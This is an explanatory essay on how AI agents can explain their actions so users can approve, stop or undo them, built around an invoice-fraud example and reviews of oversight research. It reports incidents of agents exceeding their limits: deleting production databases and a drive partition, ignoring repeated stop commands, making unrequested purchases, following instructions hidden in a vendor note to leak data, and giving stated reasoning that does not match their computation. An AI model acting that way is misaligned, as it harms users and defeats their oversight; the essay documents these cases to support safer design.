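# Explaining AI agents' actions to the users who must judge their risk

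## Agents, explanations and the user's means of control

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools that let it act on the world, for example by sending e-mail, editing files, buying goods, moving money or running commands. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. The user is the person who gives the agent its task and can allow, stop or reverse its actions. People delegate work to an agent to avoid doing every step themselves, so they do not see every step, even though the results affect them.

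What information does a user need to decide whether to allow, watch, stop or undo an agent's actions? How does that need change as agents gain autonomy, meaning that they do more before a person must decide something? Designers of autopilots and process plants have worked on versions of the first question for decades, but for trained operators of fixed machinery. An agent's user may have no training and may assign an open-ended task in one sentence.

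### How an agent acts

An agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks the goal into sub-tasks, acts by calling a tool, observes the result and updates its plan. It repeats this until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. A tool call is a structured request, such as a search query or a completed payment form, that the model writes and the surrounding software carries out. The definition also states that people oversee the agent much less often than it acts.

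*ReAct* (2022) introduced an influential early version of the loop, in which language models alternate between written reasoning and action. With access to a Wikipedia interface, these models did better on question-answering and fact-checking tests than models that generated actions alone. People can also read the written reasoning, though its value as an explanation is disputed.

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an assistant to pay a supplier's invoice for $4,800. The assistant has access to her e-mail, accounting software and bank. It finds the invoice in the mailbox, matches the amount to a purchase order and opens the bank's payment form. It then copies in the account number, which differs from the one on the supplier's earlier invoices.

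An AI assistant can copy the bank details from an invoice correctly and still send the money to a thief. New details may mean that the supplier has changed banks, but they may also come from a fraudster. Mondaq's *Supplier Invoice Fraud*, a legal guide for British businesses, describes fraudsters who announce new payment details from a lookalike email address or from the supplier's own hacked account. ITWeb's *Beyond the red flags* notes that such an invoice can carry the right order reference, familiar items and a plausible amount, and advises confirming the change through a contact channel the firm already trusts. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, puts 2025 losses from business e-mail compromise, the wider class of fraud that includes this one, at $3 billion.

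If the owner had asked a chatbot for the account number, she would have had to type it into the bank's form herself, which would have given her another chance to notice the problem. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what the model has written, whereas agents can cause harm directly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 695 publicly reported incidents, includes a small example. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and the agent bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. If it had only given him a wrong list of prices, he would have lost no money until he acted on it.

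Wrong answers can also be hard to correct. In one of the incidents, Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the statements reappeared three days after they were removed. But correcting an answer means changing the system's output, while correcting an action means restoring whatever it changed, which may depend on recovering a deleted file or on another person's goodwill.

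### Six points at which a user can manage the risk

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that developers start overseeing agents before they type a prompt. Their oversight covers settings, joint planning, live monitoring and later review. Users in general can first choose whether to delegate, then limit the agent's access, approve its actions, watch and interrupt it, undo what it has done, and seek redress. Information that helps users with one of these steps may be useless for another.

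To decide whether to delegate a task, a user needs general knowledge of the agent, including what it can do, how often it fails at this kind of task, and how bad a failure could be. She will often have to guess. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found no published internal safety results for 25 of them. They also point out that the same chat window may be used for both harmless questions and autonomous actions on the web, so a user may not expect her request to lead to consequential actions.

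Limits on access can hold even when the agent errs, but the user must know what each permission covers. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, a coding agent on a routine job deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent's access token was meant for managing internet domains but also allowed it to destroy production data, and nothing had made that clear. A limit typed into the prompt is weaker, because the model weighs it against other requests. An agent from the coding company Replit deleted a founder's database during an explicit freeze on changes. The firm's owner would do better with a bank setting, if her bank offers one, that allows payments only to accounts she has paid before than with an instruction in the prompt.

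An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five factors that should determine whether to interrupt the user: whether the action is reversible, whether it affects outside systems or other people, how confident the agent is about the user's intent, what the action costs, and whether it is new in this context. Several of these factors favor interrupting the user before a first payment to an unknown account.

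The prompt's required contents depend on what the user is approving. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes a plan preview, which shows the intended workflow before anything consequential starts, from a step confirmation, which pauses a single irreversible, ambiguous or unusual action. The invoice needs a step confirmation, because "Pay the supplier's invoice, $4,800" is a sound plan and the problem is in one field of one tool call. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes more generally that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error at that level of detail. It adds that an agent that asks after taking an irreversible action has only notified the user.

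Watching an agent is useful only if the stop control works and the display shows the current step, and preferably the next one, early enough for the user to respond. Of the 30 agents in the index, five offered a live "watch mode" and 20 had a documented way to pause or stop. These figures are based on public documentation, and the researchers did not test the controls. Two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent, gave users no easy way to step in before the task was over. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, which halts the agent, from takeover, in which the user assumes control of the task. It also notes that designers must decide whether a halted agent aborts at once or finishes its current step. A user who presses "stop" during a bank transfer needs to know whether the agent aborted the step or finished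 it.

To undo an action, the user needs to know what changed, what the earlier state was, and whether it can still be restored. Wang and colleagues argue that designers cannot add reversal afterwards, because it depends on what the operation left intact. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. In the invoice case, the owner can discard a draft payment herself, but once it is sent, getting the money back from a stranger's account takes the cooperation of banks and perhaps of the police.

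The remaining means of control is redress, which requires evidence of what the agent did, in what order, on what information and with whose permission. That evidence has to survive for some time because, according to Mondaq, invoice fraud often comes to light only when the real supplier asks for its money. By then the owner may remember little of what she approved. The law may not help her either, since English courts have barely addressed who bears such a loss.

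Much of what lets users control an agent lies outside the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how the agent is deployed, so the same model on the same task can fail in different ways under different settings. Their corpus covers only failures that reached the press or a public database, so it cannot show how common any of them is. This limitation hardly affects the claim about settings, because the incidents show users who had no working way to stop the agent or undo its actions.

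Robotics researchers had identified similar requirements earlier. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) said that a machine must be observable, predictable and directable for people to work with it as a teammate. A machine is observable if others can see the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the task and its surroundings. It is predictable if others can reasonably rely on its actions when they plan their own. It is directable if others can steer it, whether by a command or by something subtler, such as a warning. They illustrated these requirements with a field study in which scientists working with a robot in a desert could not watch it carry out their commands, did not know why it made certain decisions, and had no authority over some of its actions.

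A user may be able to observe an agent without being able to direct it. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent delete her e-mail in bulk and ignore her repeated commands to stop. She had to get to her computer and end the process there, after losing more than 200 messages. Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and say designers should aim to provide enough for the joint work.

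### Transparency, explanation and interpretability

Transparency is the degree to which a user can see what an agent is doing, why, and what is likely to follow. It is a property of the whole system, including the screen and the logs. An explanation is an answer to a user's question about an action, such as why the agent chose this account or what the payment will change. In interpretability, researchers try to work out which computations inside the model produced a given output.

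A log of four hundred tool calls may make an agent quite transparent to an engineer without answering the owner's question. It would be enough to tell the owner that the account number comes from today's invoice and that earlier payments went to a different account. Nobody has to examine the model's internal computations to explain this, and even a complete map of them would not show whether the supplier has changed banks, because the model does not contain that fact.

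The reasoning text that many agents display is not a direct view of the model's internal workings, though users can easily mistake it for one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, cautions that this text may help users monitor the agent but is not necessarily the model's full chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before its output). Syed and colleagues go further and list stated reasoning that does not reflect the actual computation as a known failure of agents. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued, ten showed detailed records of actions together with the reasoning, while six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records. Users of those six can read the agent's stated reasons but have little to check them against.

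### Trust and reliance

Trust and reliance should be considered separately because an explanation can change one without the other. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's widely used review of research on people and machines, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which for an agent's user means accepting or refusing the agent's action. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) likewise cites evidence that the trust people report can differ from what they do. A survey in which users say they trust an agent more is therefore weak evidence about their decisions.

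Over-reliance means accepting what one should refuse. A driver who follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign over-relies on it. Under-reliance is the opposite error, as when a traveller disbelieves a correct gate change on the airline's app and walks to the old gate. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) uses these terms for accepting incorrect AI output and rejecting correct AI output. Both errors are much older than language models. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit.

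Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand. For example, someone with calibrated trust might plan a picnic based on tomorrow's weather forecast but not on the forecast for three weeks ahead. Lee and See add the concepts of resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is how far that trust attaches to particular functions instead of the whole machine. The firm's owner could reasonably trust her assistant to read totals and match purchase orders but doubt that it can tell a real change of bank from a false one.

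The owner has over-relied if she approves the payment and the account belongs to a fraudster, and under-relied if she still refuses after the supplier confirms the new account by telephone. A payment that turns out well is harder to classify. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) criticises studies that infer reliance from final results alone, because such measures do not distinguish reasoned acceptance from blind compliance. An experimenter who counted only correct approvals would give the owner the same score whether she had telephoned the supplier or clicked "allow" without reading.

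## What a user needs to know to judge an action

The owner of the small firm must allow or refuse a $4,800 payment. A fact is useful to her only if it could change which choice is better. Rough estimates of what she might gain and lose show which facts meet this test.

### When approval pays

Suppose that if she refuses, she telephones the supplier and then pays the invoice herself, which takes about $5 worth of her time. Approving a correct payment saves her that $5. Call this benefit B, call the loss from approving a wrong payment L, and let p be the probability that the payment is wrong. If refusal counts as zero, approval is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, which is above zero only when

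p < B / (B + L).

If the bank cannot recall the money, L is $4,800, because the owner still owes the real supplier. The threshold is 5/4,805, or about 0.1%, and one theft cancels the savings from 960 correct payments. If she can recall the payment for $50, the threshold rises to 5/55, or about 9%. A 5% chance of error is therefore acceptable only if she can recall the payment.

The $5 is a guess, but even if she valued the saved time at $20, the threshold for an irrevocable payment would be only 0.4%. The $50 matters more, because it holds only if she notices the mistake while the bank can still act. If she has only an even chance of noticing in time, her average loss is $2,425 and the threshold falls to about 0.2%. People often discover this kind of fraud late, so a right to recall the payment may protect her less than it seems to.

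The formula also gives every dollar the same weight. A firm that could not pay its staff after losing $4,800 should require a probability of error below 0.1%.

### What an explanation is worth

An explanation that leaves the owner's choice unchanged may reassure her, but it does not improve her decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make this idea precise. They treat an explanation as a signal and value it by the improvement it allows in a specified decision. For each thing the signal might show, one works out the expected payoff of the best choice. The value of the signal is the average of these payoffs minus the expected payoff of the best choice without it:

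value = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v] ] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)],

where a is the choice, s the true state of the world, v the signal and u the payoff. If the same choice is best whatever the signal shows, the two terms are equal and the value is zero.

Their example is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless one scores 0, and not doing one scores a fixed amount in between. If that amount is 0.5, the doctor should do the biopsy when the probability of disease is above 50%. An explanation that raised her estimate from 60% to 90% would make her more confident but wouldn't change her decision.

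Suppose that 1% of payments like this invoice are wrong and that the bank cannot recall them. Without further information, the owner should refuse, because approving would lose her about $43 on average. Suppose she then gets a warning that flags 90% of bad payments and 5% of good ones. Of 100,000 payments, the warning leaves 100 of the 1,000 bad ones and 94,050 of the 99,000 good ones unflagged. The chance that an unflagged payment is bad is therefore 100 in 94,150, or 0.106%, which is just above the exact threshold of 0.104%. She should still refuse every payment, flagged or not, so the warning is worth nothing to her.

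A warning that flags 95% of bad payments, and still flags 5% of good ones, misses 50 of 1,000 bad payments. The chance that an unflagged payment is bad falls to 0.053%, so the user can approve those payments. She gains about $2.30 per payment on average, before counting the time she spends reading. A perfect warning would gain her $4.95 per payment. If she could recall any wrong payment for $50, she would approve nearly all payments even without a warning, and the 95% warning would be worth only about 23 cents per payment.

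At $30 an hour, $2.30 pays for less than five minutes of reading. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) includes the standard result that perfect information never lowers expected utility if it is received before a decision and used. But that result doesn't account for the reader's time or her mistakes.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it cannot contain more information about the world than the inputs and output do. But the owner has not read the invoices that the agent read, so an explanation can give her a fact she lacks, such as that earlier invoices named a different account. It can also help her use facts that she has in principle but would struggle to find, for instance in a long log. An explanation such as "This payment settles the invoice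 you asked me to pay" does neither.

### The contents of a useful explanation

For this calculation, the owner needs to know which payment she is judging, whether she wanted it, what she would lose if it were wrong, how likely it is to be wrong, and what she could do instead.

The explanation should begin with the exact action and its target, because B, L and p are specific to one payment. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that a prompt show the exact effect and the remaining alternatives, since a vague prompt leaves the user to check the action without evidence. The details should come from the software that will carry out the action, because an agent's paraphrase might leave out the account number.

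A payment can reach the recipient the agent intended and still be wrong because the user never authorised it. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 67.3% of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. The paper advises designers to separate what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. *When Agents Act Unwatched* gives the example that access to a shared calendar does not imply authority to cancel another person's meeting. Similarly, an owner's instruction to pay an invoice gives the agent a reason to use the bank, but does not settle whether the agent may add a new payee.

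Whether an action is authorised can depend on earlier steps that the approval request does not show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are unremarkable, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it. She needs to see her original restriction together with the file's history.

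An action's effects and their reversibility determine L. The owner needs to know what recovery would cost, how long she has and whose help she would need, so "This can be undone" is too vague. She also needs to know whether anything would remain changed even after a successful recall.

Evidence affects p only if it would look different were the payment wrong. The matching purchase order is weak evidence, because a fraudulent invoice can match it too. The new account number is stronger evidence, because most genuine invoices repeat the old number and a fraudulent invoice has to replace it. The owner also needs to know where each fact came from. Wang and colleagues point out that agents increasingly retrieve, transform and pass on information before it reaches the user, which makes its origin harder to trace. If an e-mail and its attached invoice both give the new account number, they count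 as one source.

Telling the owner that nobody has confirmed the new account is more useful than giving a percentage, which will seldom be an honest statement of uncertainty. Nobody is likely to know whether p for this payment is 0.5% or 5%, and the difference doesn't matter for an irrevocable payment, because both are far above the threshold. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that follows this principle by reporting "unknown" when its records are incomplete, so that missing evidence is not mistaken for safety.

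The explanation should also list the alternatives that the agent rejected or did not try, because the benefit of approving depends on what would happen otherwise. If the invoice is not due until next week, the owner loses almost nothing by waiting for the supplier to call back. The table shows all six items for the invoice, with invented account numbers.

| Item | For the invoice |
|---|---|
| Exact action and target | Send $4,800 now to the account ending 8830, which the firm has never paid |
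| Authorisation | The owner asked for payment of this invoice; she did not mention a new account |
| Effects and reversibility | The money leaves at once; the bank may be unable to recall it, and the firm would still owe the supplier |
| Evidence and its source | The account number appears only in today's e-mailed invoice; earlier invoices give an account ending 2417 |
| Uncertainty | Nobody has confirmed the change with the supplier |
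| Rejected alternatives | Hold the payment and call the number on file, which takes about ten minutes; or pay the old account, which the supplier may have closed |

The owner does not need all six items at equal length. "New account, not confirmed, probably irrecoverable" is enough for her to stop and call, and she can open the rest if she wants.

Hossain and colleagues tested several of these items by asking 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests from an agent. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules.

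| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

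Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. The last row tests the second way explanations can help, because an ideal reasoner would do equally well with either of the last two prompts. People approved somewhat fewer unsafe requests with the combined statement, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The combined statement brought no improvement when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt.

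The experiment had only 20 people for each prompt, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. They also added the user's restriction and the log together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Still, it supports showing users the exact action, their own instruction and the relevant history.

Even the best of these prompts would not make the invoice safe to approve. If the owner made errors at the rates in the last row, and 1% of payments were bad and could not be reversed, she would be about $7 worse off per payment than if she refused them all. This estimate is rough because people may behave differently when bad requests are rare. But it suggests that for a first payment to an unconfirmed account, the explanation should direct her to confirm the account by phone rather than try to decide by reading the screen more carefully.

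### The SAT model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a framework for deciding what an agent should display. The framework, usually called the SAT model, is well known among researchers who study military robots. It adapts the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next.

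Level 1 of the SAT model covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including planning constraints. Level 3 covers the outcome it expects, the likelihood of success or failure, and any uncertainty about the prediction. For the invoice, level 1 would show a payment of $4,800 to the account ending 8830. Level 2 would show that the agent took the account number from today's invoice and matched the amount to a purchase order. Level 3 would show that it expects the payment to settle the debt.

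A display does not have to include every level. Chen and colleagues note that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also do not expect transparency to always raise trust, since an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that operators performed better with more transparent agents and also found them more trustworthy.

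Much of the list for the invoice fits into these levels. The exact action belongs in level 1, the evidence in level 2, and the effects and uncertainty in level 3. Level 2 can also show rejected alternatives. Chen and colleagues describe a display that shows each unmanned vehicle on a map, with larger icons for vehicles that will arrive sooner and more solid icons for vehicles better equipped for the job. An operator can quickly see why the agent didn't choose the nearest vehicle.

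None of the three level definitions mentions authorisation. Level 1 shows the agent's goal, and the operator has to compare it with what she wanted. Chen and colleagues make this explicit in their example of a robot attached to a squad of soldiers, where the operator checks whether the robot is acting as she intended. This is reasonable for a trained operator with a defined mission. It works less well for someone who typed one sentence an hour ago, and worse still if hidden text in a document has since changed the agent's goal.

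The definitions also leave out reversibility. A designer could include it among the predicted consequences at level 3, but the model does not require this, so a display could cover all three levels without telling the owner that the bank cannot recall the money. Chen and colleagues only partly cover the source of evidence. They discuss displays that use colour to show how reliable a source is, but their main concerns are sensor quality and the age of information, not deliberate deception such as a fake invoice.

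The SAT model includes information that the list for a single approval lacks, such as the agent's progress and past performance. A person supervising a robot for an hour needs this information more than someone answering one question about a payment.

Chen and colleagues conclude from research on how people respond to losses that military displays should express uncertainty as the chance of success rather than failure. Doing so would be harmful here, because "99% likely to be correct" would sound safe to the firm's owner, although a 1% chance of error is nearly ten times her threshold. They also observe that people misjudge extreme probabilities, which is another reason to tell her that the account is unconfirmed instead of giving her a number.

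*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) applies similar levels to how agents communicate their intentions, and warns that the wrong amount of detail can overload users or make them trust the agent too little. In a highly familiar task, users can often infer an agent's intentions from its visible actions alone. A regular payment to a familiar account might therefore need only one line of explanation, while the explanation of a first payment to a new account needs to include the payment's source and consequences.

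### Ranking the moments that need disclosure

An agent may take dozens of steps in a task, and a full explanation of each would take the user more time to read than the agent saves. A design team therefore has to choose which steps to show and which should wait for the user's approval. In *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, Yocco describes a method for making these choices, based on his work as a user-experience researcher.

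The method begins with a step called a Decision Node Audit. Designers and engineers draw every step of the agent's work and mark the places where it makes a best guess instead of following a fixed rule. They then write a plain message for each one. In one case, an insurer called Meridian (not its real name) had an agent that produced more than 50 logged events for each accident claim. The team hid a routine server check but showed the comparison of the repair estimate with the car's book value, because it affected the customer's payout.

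An Impact/Risk Matrix then sorts the steps by how much is at stake and whether the user can reverse them. The agent can take a low-impact step, such as renaming a file, on its own and log it. If a step has high impact but is reversible, the agent goes ahead, notifies the user and lets her review or undo it. Before a step that has high impact and is irreversible, such as deleting a server, the agent must stop, explain what it plans to do and get permission. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar sorting by impact and reversibility. Fixed rules block some actions and let low-risk ones through, and a person decides the rest. Categories that are too coarse block safe actions, and very fine ones are hard to maintain.

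For the approval threshold, the matrix ranks steps by L and would correctly stop the agent before an irrevocable payment of $4,800. The audit alone might miss the problem, because copying an account number from an invoice involves no guess.

The matrix also depends on the team's judgement of which actions are reversible. Yocco's table lists sending a draft to a client as reversible, but once the client has read the draft, the sender cannot undo that.

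Despite its name, the matrix does not include p, the chance of error. Suppose the firm also pays $4,800 in rent each month to an account it has used for years, with a one in 100,000 chance of error. The expected loss is about five cents, compared with $48 for the payment to the new supplier account, which has a 1% chance of error. The matrix puts both payments in the same cell, so an agent using it would interrupt the owner for both. If the agent ranked payments by p × L instead, it would interrupt her only for the supplier payment.

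A simple sign that something is unusual is often enough to improve on this, so a designer does not need exact probabilities. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) suggest that surprising steps may deserve more explanation than expected ones. They imagine a social-media agent that reports every minor change, so its user overlooks the one notice that matters, about a post that the agent has moved to coincide with a sensitive event. Users also seem to want checks where the stakes are high, at least in software. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 65% wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

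The evidence for Yocco's method is thin. He relies on cases from his own practice and on his "Wait, Why?" test, in which people think aloud while watching an agent, and a researcher notes each moment of confusion. In a study of a healthcare scheduling assistant, participants stared at a static screen for four seconds and asked whose calendar the agent was checking. Clearer status messages made them less anxious. The test can show when users want information, but it will miss a dangerous step that looks normal to them. Yocco reports that the new messages at Meridian restored customers' confidence, but this does not show that customers became better at spotting a wrong assessment.

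A related approach, having users check an agent's work during a task, has been tested more rigorously. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people deal with agents' errors. The participants typically checked the result, searched the history from the beginning for the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo the work from there. The researchers then built a model that places checks during a task to minimise the total time a user can expect to spend. In an experiment, 48 people each tried both these intermediate checks and a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 people preferred them.

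This is good evidence that calculating where to place checks can work better than always asking at the end. But Zhou and colleagues count only time, because they assume users can correct an error and redo the work. To place a check before the invoice payment, their model would also have to count the $4,800, which redoing the work would not recover.

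## How explanations of an action are produced

How an explanation is generated depends largely on how the agent chooses its actions. Some agents follow a tree of goals that a programmer wrote. Others pick the action with the highest learned score, or search for the most efficient plan. For these agents, software can build an explanation from the goals, scores or plans that determined the action. A language model contains no such labelled parts, so an agent built on one explains its actions by writing more text.

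### Agents with explicit goals

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores facts about the world ("beliefs"), goals ("desires") and the plans it has committed to ("intentions") as separate items in a program. Programmers usually arrange its options in a goal-plan tree, with the main goal at the top and actions at the bottom. The agent must complete every branch below some goals and choose one branch below others.

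*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the example of an agent that can get coffee in three ways. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can get better coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or buy good coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen, and someone asks why it fetched that card.

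The software answers from the tree, the list of actions performed and a record of which conditions held. It works upwards from the action and collects the goals that the action served, the conditions that made it possible or ruled out alternatives, and any stored preference for the chosen option over another available one. Suppose Ann is out, a colleague's card is available and the agent has money. The full answer then has six factors:

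- the agent had the goal of getting kitchen coffee;
- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

People often ask a narrower question, such as why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's. Researchers call the alternative the foil. Winikoff's method uses the foil to filter the explanation. The software finds the point in the tree where the paths to the action and the foil separate, and drops the goals and choices above that point. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the person asking had no objection to those. The two remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred that card.

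How much naming a foil shortens the explanation depends on the foil. Under the same rules, if a person asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, the answer still includes all six factors, because those paths separate at the top of the tree. The answer also includes all six if the person names no foil, because the software then includes every factor that bears on any possible foil. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared full answers with contrastive answers, which respond to questions that name a foil. Once the full answer had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly constant, so the reduction grew with the length of the full answer.

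If the invoice assistant were a BDI agent, its tree might include a choice between the account on the invoice and the account on file. The owner could ask "Why the account ending 8830 instead of 2417?" and learn that the invoice lists 8830 and the agent prefers the invoice to the file. She would see that this is a bad rule. But the answer can contain only what the programmer put in the tree. If the tree has no condition for confirming a new account, no "why" question will reveal that nobody confirmed this one.

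Winikoff also ran an online study, which had 104 participants after he excluded careless and inconsistent responses. He randomly assigned them to read full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Each person read six short scenarios, three about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone, and rated their trust in the system and whether it had acted correctly. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation.

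People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios, the full explanation in two, and neither clearly in the other two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula", which explains why the robot didn't toss the pancake but omits that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have been thinking of tossing, and recommends letting users name the foil, the alternative they have in mind.

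Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones (medians of about 3.5 to 3.7 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.2), but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation (medians of 3.3 and 3.5). In two scenarios, people who had read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who had read none. Winikoff writes in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust, but that difference was not statistically significant. He treats both systems as trustworthy, so the study cannot show whether either kind of explanation would help people notice a mistake.

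### Learned policies

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has a policy instead of a goal tree. The policy is a rule that selects an action in each situation, and the agent learns it from numerical rewards. Many such agents estimate Q(s, a), the total reward they can expect if they take action a in state s and then follow the policy, with later rewards usually counting for less. They take the action with the highest Q. If one action has a Q of 12 and another has 10, these values show which action the agent will take, but they don't explain why.

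Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the parts of the score separate. The designer divides the reward into meaningful types. For a strategy game, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) suggests types such as damage to enemies and damage to allies. The agent learns one estimate for each type c, and these add up to the whole score:

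Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, the software subtracts one set of estimates from the other:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

The user reads the differences as a bar chart, in which positive bars are reasons for a₁ and negative bars are reasons against it. Suppose a delivery robot chooses route A over route B:

| Component | Route A | Route B | Difference |
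|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −4 | −7 | +3 |
| Damage risk | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | −6 | −8 | +2 |

A chart with a dozen reward types would be hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The software adds advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds the total of the disadvantages. Route A's disadvantages add up to 1 and its advantage on time is 3, so the explanation for choosing it consists only of the time it saves. If route A also had an advantage of 0.5 on fuel, the explanation would omit it.

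To pick which disadvantages to show, the software adds up all the selected advantages except the smallest, then looks for the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds this total. Here only one advantage was selected, so the total is 0 and the damage risk of 1 is enough. The user can read "Route A, because the time it saves outweighs the added risk of damage."

If the difference on damage risk were −4 and route A also had an advantage of 2 on fuel, the explanation would need both time and fuel, since 3 + 2 is greater than 4. Damage risk would explain why time alone was not enough, because removing fuel would leave only 3, which is less than 4.

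These numbers depend on how the designer weighted time against damage. A user who cares more than three times as much about damage as the reward assumes should choose route B. The chart can help her notice this disagreement only if she knows what a point of damage risk means. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives real figures from a game-playing agent, whose preferred move scored 0.396 higher on one component and 0.047 lower on the other. The comparison shows which component decided the move, but a layperson cannot tell whether 0.047 is a large sacrifice.

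The components' estimates can also be wrong. In an earlier training method called HRA, each component learns as if it alone will choose all the agent's later actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested this method in a small grid world containing gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs. The agent reached the cell just below the treasure, then kept walking into a wall until the game ended, collecting neither the gold nor the treasure. Because reaching the treasure would end the game, the gold component gave a higher score to staying and collecting gold later, while the treasure component's estimate for staying still included the treasure.

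An explanation based on these estimates would give a user false expectations, even though it reported the agent's scores correctly. Juozapaitis and colleagues use a different update, which trains every component on the assumption that the agent's next action will be the best one overall. They prove that the components converge to the right values when the agent stores a separate estimate for every state and action. In the grid world, a version with a simple network also ended with almost no error.

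Designers usually have to prepare for such explanations before training. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) proves that the future states on which an ordinary Q-learning agent's scores are based cannot be recovered from the scores afterwards, and proposes recording them during training. Dividing the reward into components by hand also takes work, so *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model rewrite the reward function's code to report named components separately. A programmer can check that the components add up to the original reward, but has to judge whether the names describe them properly.

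*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several projects that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation. None of these combinations could add a consideration that the reward omits. If the designer of a payment agent rewarded it only for speed and for matching amounts, a chart of the reward's components would have no bar for fraud.

### Planners and the user's picture of the task

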